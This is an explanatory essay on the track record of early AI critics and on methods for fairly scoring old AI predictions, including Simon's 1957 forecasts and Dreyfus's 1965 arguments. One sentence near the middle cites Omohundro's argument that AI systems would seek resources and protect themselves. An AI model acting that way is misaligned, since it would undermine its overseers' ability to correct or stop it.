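# The track record of past critics of artificial intelligence, and what it says about dissent on AI risk

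## Who were the critics, and what were they criticising?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Researchers date the field to 1956, when a group of them met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes the field's highest goal as a computer system with the reasoning ability of an adult human. Many researchers expected to reach that goal within a few decades. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

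Artificial intelligence attracted critics almost at once. The best known from the 1960s to the 1980s are Hubert Dreyfus, James Lighthill, Joseph Weizenbaum and John Searle. Their track record has some bearing on the current argument about AI risk. Some of today's dissenters say that AI companies underestimate the danger of what they are building, while others say that talk of danger is overblown. Either group can find an earlier critic who seems to prove its point.

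### The four and their standing

Dreyfus was a philosopher who taught theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. Dreyfus's students there told him, Brey writes, that the computer had made those theories obsolete. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess the AI work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. The result was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which grew out of a talk Dreyfus gave at RAND in August 1964. Newell and Simon attacked the paper, but RAND released it anyway, with a note that the views were Dreyfus's own. Dreyfus argued that people take in situations in ways that no digital computer program could reproduce. He expanded this argument into a book, *What Computers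 Can't Do*, in 1972.

Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, was an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, was getting more and more AI applications, and its chairman wanted a view from someone outside the field. Lighthill dated his survey July 1972, and the council published it early in 1973. He acknowledged in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that he was a lay person and had based it on two months of reading, conversation and letters. He found that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth meeting and one of the people Lighthill had consulted, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the report referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

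Weizenbaum had worked with computers for two decades before he published criticism of them. According to the MIT News obituary *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*, he helped design and build a digital computer at Wayne University in Detroit, joined the General Electric team that built the first computer system for banking, and came to MIT in 1963. He also wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation, and was shocked that many users confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976, when he was a professor of computer science at MIT.

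Searle taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980, he criticised a view he named "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle accepted the answer but denied that the program understood the story.

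Of these four, only Weizenbaum was an insider, in the sense of having done technical work in AI before or while criticising it. Dreyfus was probably the next closest to the field. He read the technical papers line by line and had a contract with RAND, but his training and his argument came from philosophy. Searle, also a philosopher, knew Schank's programs and tried his argument out on several AI researchers. Lighthill was the furthest from the field by his own account, although as a mathematician he could follow the literature more easily than most outsiders, and his opinion went straight to the body that paid for the research. Less famous critics with technical standing included Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Anthony Oettinger, who both worked on machine translation and lost faith in it, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading AI researchers who published a critique of a rival approach in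 1969.

Three of the famous critics were outsiders whose arguments received attention, so it is a mistake to treat the group as whistleblowers. What happened to a philosopher's 1965 argument is at best indirect evidence about an engineer's warning today.

### Symbolic AI and the combinatorial explosion

These critics were mostly responding to symbolic AI, the approach that dominated from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which programmers give the machine explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Brey stresses that the rules are formal. A computer processes the symbol "dog" by its form alone, as a clerk could file cards in a language the clerk cannot read. The approach had early successes. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

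A second school existed from the beginning. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (the philosopher and his brother) describe it as an attempt to simulate the interactions of neurons, with learning rather than problem solving as its model of intelligence. It produced the neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on examples. Minsky and Papert criticised this approach, which was the weaker of the two schools for most of the period.

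Symbolic programs typically worked by search, which meant generating possibilities, testing or scoring them, and keeping the best. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a program could do this for chess. The program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, down to some fixed depth. It scores each position at that depth with a formula that gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on down to one for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. It then works backwards to choose its next move, assuming that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the machine and that the machine will always make the best move available.

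The trouble is that the number of lines grows so quickly with each move. A typical chess position allows about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead, one by each player, gives 30 × 30 = 900 lines. Looking six moves ahead gives 30⁶, or 729 million. At a millionth of a second per line, a speed that Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would need about twelve minutes to choose a move. Looking eight moves ahead would multiply the number of lines by another 900 and take more than a week. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further in the same time.

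This is the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search multiplies with each further step or fact. Lighthill was thinking particularly of a program with a large store of facts, which has to consider how they combine. There are 161,700 ways to pick three facts from 100, and about 166 million ways to pick three from 1,000.

Researchers hoped to reduce the search with heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program skip most of the possibilities. Shannon suggested that a chess program should concentrate on checks, captures and threats. If such rules cut the 30 moves at every turn to the three most promising, a program looking six moves ahead would have 3⁶ = 729 lines to examine instead of 729 million. That is closer to how people play. In one experiment that Shannon reports, a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. But the rules must not discard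 the right move, and Shannon warned that strong moves often look bad at first, for instance because they leave a piece open to capture.

Much of the early dispute was about whether anyone could find good enough heuristics. Newell and Simon thought that people solve problems by heuristic search, so studying people carefully would reveal the heuristics. Dreyfus answered that every heuristic so far either excluded some possibly good moves or failed to prevent a combinatorial explosion. He also doubted that a chess master searches at all before something on the board catches the eye. Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on its failure to reckon with the combinatorial explosion, and he saw even the success of heuristics as a setback. He used "heuristic program" to mean one that stores a large amount of human experience with the type of problem at hand. He reasoned that if only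 such programs work, much of their intelligence comes from the people who supplied the experience.

### What came afterwards

The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after 1973, according to the overview that accompanies Lighthill's report in an online archive. Symbolic AI recovered as expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. Zhang (2022), in *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, counts thousands of them in the 1980s, though MYCIN, the medical program that many of them copied, never went into clinical use. Then the market collapsed. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, dates peak attendance at AI conferences to 1986 and the lowest attendance to about 1999.

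Meanwhile, other methods were making progress. From the 1970s, a group at IBM built speech recognition on statistics from large collections of text, with little hand-written linguistic knowledge. Neural networks became easier to train after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a way to adjust the weights in networks with several layers. Ten years later, banks were using such networks to read cheques. But neural networks stayed marginal until 2012, when one from Hinton's group in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

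Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they are the basis of today's chatbots and agents. The public came to know them in 2022 through OpenAI's ChatGPT. *The Limits of Computation* identifies ELIZA as a precursor to ChatGPT. By the end of 2026 these models also work as agents, which take a goal from a user, break it into steps, run other software, check the results and continue for hours with little supervision. Agents write a large amount of working software and prove new mathematical theorems. Almost nothing about how the models acquired these abilities resembles the hand-written rules of the 1960s, so a critic could have been right about symbolic AI and still wrong about computers in general.

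### Three questions that people run together

The four critics were also arguing about different things. Dreyfus asked only how far programmers could get a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. He set aside whether a robot could fall in love or be conscious. Lighthill asked a similar but narrower and more practical question, whether the research was making progress and whether there were good reasons to put resources into it. Events can settle questions of this sort if enough time passes and the critic has stated clearly enough what he ruled out.

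Searle asked whether a machine that could converse like a person would understand what it was saying. He supposed a program whose answers in Chinese nobody could tell from a native speaker's, and argued that there would still be no understanding behind them. Because he assumes the machine can converse perfectly well, neither a chatbot's successes nor its failures are evidence about whether he was right. People who quote Searle as having said that computers would never hold a proper conversation are confusing him with another critic.

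Weizenbaum mainly asked whether people should use machines for certain purposes, even if the machines could manage them. *A Computer and Its Man*, a review that RAND distributed, describes his book as an attempt to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that some kinds of research ought not to be done. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he allowed that AI might be possible but objected to letting computers make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. He had for years been moving away from the question of whether machines could be intelligent. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces this shift to a 1962 article in which he discussed how easily a computer could mislead people into thinking it was intelligent, and left aside whether it could be.

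Not all of his contemporaries read him this way. McCarthy took the book's first main point to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, and Weizenbaum (1976) replied that this was a misreading. McCarthy's reading had some basis, because the book does make claims about what computers can never do, including that they will always lack wisdom. Weizenbaum used that claim to support a moral conclusion, but it is still a claim about machines. The book also warns about what would happen to people who came to rely on computers. Unlike the moral conclusion, those warnings can be checked against what people have since done.

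## How can an old prediction about AI be scored fairly?

Whether an old critic was right often depends on which claim the reader checks and when. Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years had failed by 1967. Anyone who replied that no computer would ever beat the champion seemed right in 1967 but had been proved wrong by 1997. To compare such people, a scorer needs one set of rules for all of them, chosen before anyone knows how each person will score.

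### The rules

The scorer starts from the claim as its author first published it, with the surrounding passage. Popular accounts often skip this step. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, written around 2001, says Simon promised that machines would do any human work by 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, traces the claim to 1960, with a deadline of twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He was describing what machines would be technically able to do, and he did not expect them to take all the jobs. His forecast still failed, but it differed from the magazine's version.

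Then the scorer decides what kind of claim the prediction makes. A forecast says that something will happen, usually by some date. A claim about a method says that a particular technique will not reach a goal, though other techniques might. An impossibility claim says that no computer, or no digital computer, will ever do the thing. A warning of harm says that a use or property of computers will have a stated bad effect. A moral claim says that people ought not to do something. The distinction matters because an event can refute one kind of claim without refuting another. A neural network that translates well refutes "computers cannot translate" but has no bearing on "hand-written grammar rules will never translate well".

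Every claim also needs a time horizon. If the author gave a date, the scorer uses it. If not, the scorer has to infer one from the context and say so. For example, "within a generation" means at most thirty years, and advice to a funding body concerns roughly the period of the grants. Some claims are too vague for the scorer to infer a date, such as Simon's prediction in the same 1957 talk that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds.

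Last, the scorer writes down what would have shown the claim to be false, preferably before looking up what happened, and gives one of five verdicts:

- Held up: the claim is still true, or the predicted event happened on time.
- Held for a time: the claim was true over the stated or implied period, and later developments overtook it.
- Failed: the author's deadline passed without the event, or something happened that the author had ruled out.
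- Undecided: the horizon is still open, or the evidence points both ways.
- Cannot be scored: no event would clearly refute the claim, either because the wording is too loose or because the claim is a moral one.

If a forecast gave a date and the event happened later, the forecast was still wrong. The late event is worth recording separately, because it affects how we judge the people who said it would never happen.

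### Hindsight and second thoughts

Anyone who scores an old prediction already knows what happened, and that knowledge distorts their judgement. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes two forms of it. People become convinced that events were inevitable and that everyone at the time should have foreseen them. They also misremember having been right when they were wrong.

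Armstrong and colleagues propose setting aside everything that came later and asking what a well-informed reader should have thought at the time. They try this on the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting. Its organisers had long experience of turning complicated problems into working models, split the task into parts, and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Computers were already doing calculations that only very able people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder. There were some grounds for doubt even then, because the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had only 73,728 bits of memory, and anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Still, Armstrong and colleagues think a fair reader would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Hubert Dreyfus,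 an outsider who attacked the field ten years later, even though they call his criticism prescient.

Whether a claim came true is a separate question from whether people at the time had good reason to believe it. The five verdicts cover only the first question. The second is much harder to answer honestly. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper, Muehlhauser guessed that it would have been persuasive at the time, but admitted that he could never know what it was like to read it without knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

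An author's later account of what a claim meant also does not count, because it may be shaped by hindsight. Dreyfus eventually said that he had never called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit to progress. Dreyfus may have been sincere, but someone deciding in 1965 whether to fund a laboratory could act only on what he had written by then. The same rule applies to optimists. John McCarthy recalled in 2006 that Dartmouth had fallen short of his expectations because AI turned out to be harder than the group had thought, but that does not make the 1955 proposal more ambitious than its text. If someone denies having made a statement at all, the denial is relevant, because there may be no claim to score.

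### The 2014 method and the Kurzweil test

Armstrong and colleagues define a prediction as any statement about future AI that evidence could refute, and they sort predictions into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing Alan Turing's test of conversation by 2000. Scenarios are claims about what will follow if some condition holds, for example that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a course of action will succeed, for example that scanning a brain and simulating it will produce AI. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers everything else, including obstacles, impossibility claims and generalisations about the field.

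That last group is too broad for judging critics, because most of their claims fall into it. Testing "this technique will not work" takes different evidence from testing "no machine can do this", and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the other. Moral claims don't fit the 2014 scheme, since no evidence could refute them.

More unusually, the paper also draws testable predictions from philosophical arguments. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible, because of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. In any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, one can build a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence". The system cannot prove it, but Lucas thought people can see that it is true. His argument sets no limit on what a machine might visibly do, so it is unclear how to test it. Armstrong and colleagues start from the intuition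 behind the argument, that such sentences pose a real problem for building AI, and derive the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced systems. They derive three predictions from John Searle's argument about understanding in the same way.

The technique makes more of the literature usable, but an extracted prediction is partly the work of the person who extracted it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the original author may reject it, and they warn against exaggerating arguments one dislikes or toning down those one favours. It seems fair to give critics less credit for an extracted prediction than for one they wrote down.

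Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, made dated forecasts in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described the world of 2009. His predictions for that year were split into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged in random order. One volunteer judged all 172, and nobody judged fewer than ten. A statement counted as true if it was true by 2011, which allowed two years' grace. The volunteers made 531 assessments: 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false and 11% impossible to classify.

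The paper puts Kurzweil's success rate at 42%, and calls it impressive because many of the statements were specific. That judgement takes difficulty into account, since a list with more obvious statements would have scored higher. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him much higher scores of 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Independent markers also disagreed with each other. A second group of volunteers, in a less careful test, rated 57% of the predictions false or weakly false, against 46% in the main test. Percentages like these therefore have a wide margin of error, even when the predictions have dates and the markers have no stake in the result.

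Some of the paper's verdicts are now out of date. It said in 2014 that nobody had yet accomplished any of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which were to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. By the end of 2026, models use language fluently, have solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still direct the work of improving them. The paper is right that the tasks were much harder than the organisers expected, but it is no longer true that none has been accomplished. Its preference for Dreyfus over the Dartmouth group also reflects the evidence available in 2014. The group's conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence now looks more plausible, and Dreyfus's suggestion that the limit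 might be near looks less so. No comparable development has undermined the paper's view of Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves. The paper accepts that this could happen but doubts that it must.

### Simon's four predictions

Simon's ten-year predictions make a good worked example because they are short and have a definite date. He delivered them at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was 14 November 1967. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

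Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show the evidence behind Simon's predictions: his own Logic Theorist; other programs that could tell a letter O from an A, play a fair game of draughts (checkers) and design small electric motors; and a University of Illinois computer that composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few, then made the predictions anyway.

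Simon said that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. This would be wrong if the champion in November 1967 was human and the rules had not kept computers out. The prediction failed, and the best evidence comes from someone on Simon's side. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a memo written two months after the deadline, defended Simon against the charge of exaggerating his progress. He argued that Simon had never suggested a champion program was near. Papert granted that one of Simon's experiments supported his theory of chess, but added that this was "a very far cry from making a champion chess machine".

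In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. This was thirty years later than Simon had predicted, and by a different method than he had expected. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* explains that Simon's own chess programs imitated the highly selective search of human players, while the stronger programs that came later relied on massive computing power. Simon was right that a computer could beat the champion, but Deep Blue's win does little to support his reasons for thinking so.

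The next prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The best-known candidate in the 1960s was a neat proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which one reviewer credited to Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about AD 300. Papert traced its rediscovery to the Dartmouth summer of 1956, when Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for a future program and people tried them by hand. So the theorem was not new, and no computer had found the proof. In 1960 Gelernter also forecast that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which Dreyfus reports did not happen.

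Simon's second prediction had clearly come true by November 2026, though the exact date depends on what counts as an important theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. One could quibble that Bernhard Riemann discovered the statement in 1859 and that Alpöge guided the approach, but this was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues had used it as their example of a problem that needs insight and whose solution date nobody could predict.

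The other two predictions are harder to score. Simon said that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", but he didn't say how many critics, or which ones. He told the same audience that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting. The prediction cannot be scored, because on a loose reading it was nearly true the day he made it, and a strict reader could require general acclaim.

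Simon also said that within the decade "most theories in psychology" would be written as computer programs, or would at least describe in words what such programs are like. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that calling a program a psychological theory was a bold claim for almost anyone but Simon, and report that psychologists heavily criticized the talk. If most of the profession rejected the premise, most of its theories can hardly have been programs in 1967, so the prediction failed. Whether it has come true since depends on what counts as describing a program in words. A theory that describes memory as the storage and retrieval of information might count, and someone would have to go through the theories and decide.

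| Predicted in 1957 | Verdict at November 1967 | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | Failed | Yes, in effect, from 1997 |
| Computer proves an important new theorem | Failed | Yes |
| Critics accept computer music as valuable | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about them | Failed | Undecided |

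### Why the constant naysayer looks good

A verdict leaves out how confident the forecaster was. Scoring confidence requires probabilities, which the early critics did not give. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the result over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose a critic in 1957 had given each of Simon's predictions a 10% chance. The critic would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 for each prediction that did not come true and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for each one that did. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

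In November 1967 the critic scores 0.01, which is close to perfect, on each of the three predictions that can be scored. An enthusiast who had said 90% scores 0.81. If both had given the same odds for the end of 2026 instead, the critic would score 0.81 on chess and the theorem, and the enthusiast would score 0.01. Only the horizon differs between the two cases, so a scorer has to fix the horizon before giving any credit.

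A prediction that AI will never do something is the extreme case. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of years without one can confirm it. Unless somebody proves the task impossible, the prediction can only fail or remain undecided, and until it fails it appears correct. Someone who said in 1957 that no machine would ever beat the world chess champion would have seemed right for forty years.

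Asking the question afresh every year makes the problem worse. Someone who knew nothing about chess programs could have said each January, from 1958 to 1997, that a computer had a 10% chance of beating the champion that year. They would have scored 0.01 thirty-nine times and 0.81 once, in the year Deep Blue won. Their average Brier score would have been 0.03, which is excellent. Saying 1% every year would have scored slightly better, at about 0.025.

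If a fraction *f* of the predicted events happen, a person who says 10% every time gets an average score of 0.01 + 0.8*f*. That is better than the score of a person who always says 50%, as long as fewer than three events in ten happen. Most bold ten-year forecasts about AI in the 1960s failed, so a critic could have scored better than the optimists by giving every forecast a low probability, without understanding anything about computers.

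A critic should therefore be compared with the constant naysayer, because doing better than Simon is too easy. A critic can beat the naysayer only by being more specific, for example by saying which tasks would prove hard and which easy, or what would go wrong with a method. Someone who said that programs would master draughts long before they could translate a newspaper risked being wrong about the order, which the naysayer never does.

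### How the optimists did

The same rules should apply to the critics' opponents. The Dartmouth proposal is more modest than its reputation suggests. Its only dated forecast is that a chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems it lists in a summer. The proposal does not define a significant advance, so the forecast cannot be scored, though a generous judge might count it as correct because Minsky's rules for geometry came out of that summer and were the basis of Gelernter's program.

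Minsky's 1967 forecast is bolder. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, and the forecast failed because computers could by then beat the chess champion but could not hold a conversation.

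An even bolder forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Muehlhauser collects the evidence against the quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and said in an interview published in 1997 that it was made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the name of its robot, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. No copy of the rebuttal has been found, so some doubt remains, but the forecast should not count against Minsky.

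Minsky's later account of what he believed in 1970 should not count in his favor either. He said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find that Minsky held this view dates from 1981, and a forecast that wide could hardly be proved wrong in anyone's lifetime.

Most writers who want numbers use a collection of 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, commissioned the collection. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed it first, and the 2014 paper repeats the results. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 26 years and show no sign of converging. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and this was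 equally true of the failed forecasts and the rest.

Both papers also report that experts' and non-experts' forecasts look the same. People still repeat this finding, but it is based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The analysis had instead used a column recording whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. As a result, several people, including Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, but maintained that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, since their forecasts contradict each other and many have already failed.

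When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, differences did appear. Of the researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and the percentages measure optimism rather than accuracy.

The collection is also a poor guide to what the early field believed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and doubtful entries and kept 65 forecasts, only six of them from before 1980. All six were more optimistic than the median for the whole set, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. But these are public statements, and AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

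The one early survey supports this. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median at 50 years, later than in most surveys since 2005, though the form seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50. The largest and least optimistic group was right, since ChatGPT, released 50 years later in 2022, was not the equal of an adult human.

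Muehlhauser reaches a similar view of the whole period. Overoptimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some founders did expect something like human-level AI within a couple of decades. I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994. But most publications of the time give no date at all, some of the most quoted forecasts are milder in context, and the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems with narrow commercial uses. The optimists also did not persuade everyone. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky both pressed John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more from computers. Minsky offered to bet that an existing machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

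Many technical people in the 1960s and early 1970s doubted the predicted timetable for AI, so Dreyfus, Lighthill and the other critics deserve credit for foresight only where they said something more definite than that AI would take longer.

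## Was Dreyfus right about what computers could not do?

In his 1965 paper for RAND, Dreyfus described three abilities that people use in thinking and argued that digital computers could not have them. He also sorted intellectual tasks into those that programmers would master and those they would not. Some of these claims held up well, and others turned out to be badly wrong.

### Three human abilities

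Much of the paper is a close reading of transcripts in which people solved problems aloud for Newell and Simon. In one of them, a chess player remarks that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through what would happen if he pushed a pawn and the bishop retreated. Dreyfus called the second part "counting out" and accepted that computers could do it, but he was interested in how the player came to notice the rook. The player could hardly have checked every piece and its possible defenders, because Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions per move, and he needed many of those for counting out.

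Dreyfus's explanation was fringe consciousness, a notion he took from the psychologist William James. People take in much that they never attend to directly, and it affects how they see what they do attend to. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because we are dimly aware of the house behind it. In the same way, he thought, pieces all over the board make one corner of it look promising or dangerous. One could reply that the player does search, only unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why such a fast and accurate search would stop at the rook and leave the rest to slow, conscious effort. That is a good question, but a brain might well use a quick, rough method to pick out a few possibilities and a slow, exact one to check them, and a programmer can give a computer both.

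The second ability was telling the essential from the accidental. The evidence came from the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that worked on a puzzle by repeatedly reducing the difference between the current state and the goal. Newell and Simon compared its steps with those of a person solving the same logic problem. The person realised that a rule should have been applied to only one side of the formula, and went back to fix it. Nothing in the program corresponded to this. Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a program that planned by ignoring small changes to a formula and working on the large ones first. But before it ran, they had themselves divided the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought the insight lay in that division, and he had a point. Lighthill later made much the same complaint about heuristics.

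Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Even in context the phrase is imprecise, but it is precise enough to get the intended result. Dreyfus believed that a computer would have to remove the ambiguity altogether. He also thought recognising complicated patterns required all three abilities together. We recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical Cézanne, and there may be no single trait that every Cézanne shares.

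### Three arguments for a limit

None of this showed that a computer had to fail. A machine might reach the same answers in a different way, and Dreyfus admitted that he could not set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. So he turned from the processing of information to the information itself, arguing that nobody can give a digital computer some of the information people use, because the machine accepts only separate, unambiguous items.

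Dreyfus gave the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to those facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A machine could never finish checking every fact that might be relevant, but if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought people avoid this dilemma by keeping all these possibilities on the fringe of consciousness.

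Papert objected that this sets a strange standard. Anyone without superhuman speed and knowledge will also sometimes do worse than another person, or even than an unintelligent machine. Most bettors know nothing about the horse's allergies. The argument shows that no finite machine is infallible, but not whether a machine could bet as well as people do.

Dreyfus's argument from needs is about problems that nobody has stated clearly. To plan a solution, a program must know which facts are relevant and which operations matter. A second program written to work that out would have to know the same things about its own task, and so on without end unless the programmer supplies the answer. Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they have needs. A need often begins as a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and we find out what we needed only when we discover what relieves it,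 so nobody could have entered the need into a machine beforehand.

Dreyfus's last argument is about context. A word gets its meaning from its context, but the context consists of other words, which get their meaning partly from this one. A computer that has to settle every meaning exactly therefore can't settle any of them without first settling all the others. People avoid this circle by leaving meanings loose and making them only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like who is on the offensive, and a full definition of those things would have to mention danger. But a chess program does not need a full definition of danger, because it can play the moves out and check whether it loses the piece.

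Dreyfus conceded that, because the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in theory reproduce what it does by solving the equations that describe it. He dismissed this as useless in practice, since nobody knew the equations and even the simplest reaction would take far too long to calculate. He therefore expected machines capable of everyday thinking to be of a new, non-digital kind.

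### The four areas

Dreyfus used these arguments to divide intelligent activity into four areas and to forecast how digital computers would do in each. In simplified form:

| Area in 1965 | Examples | How people learn it | Prospects for digital computers | Number in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Repetition | Programmable | I |
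| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Clear examples | Totally intractable | IV |
| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs by a mechanical procedure, reading a typed page | Rules | Programmable | II |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs with no mechanical procedure, complex patterns in noise | Rules and practice | Only to a small extent | III |

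The numbers are confusing because Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, moved the non-formal area to the end. He worried that even this order was too encouraging, since it made everyday activity look like a more complicated kind of chess, when he thought it was more primitive and entirely different in kind. His forecasts hardly changed. He now called complex formal tasks "only partially programmable" and still called non-formal ones totally intractable, though he limited this claim to reproducing adult behaviour "directly" with discrete techniques.

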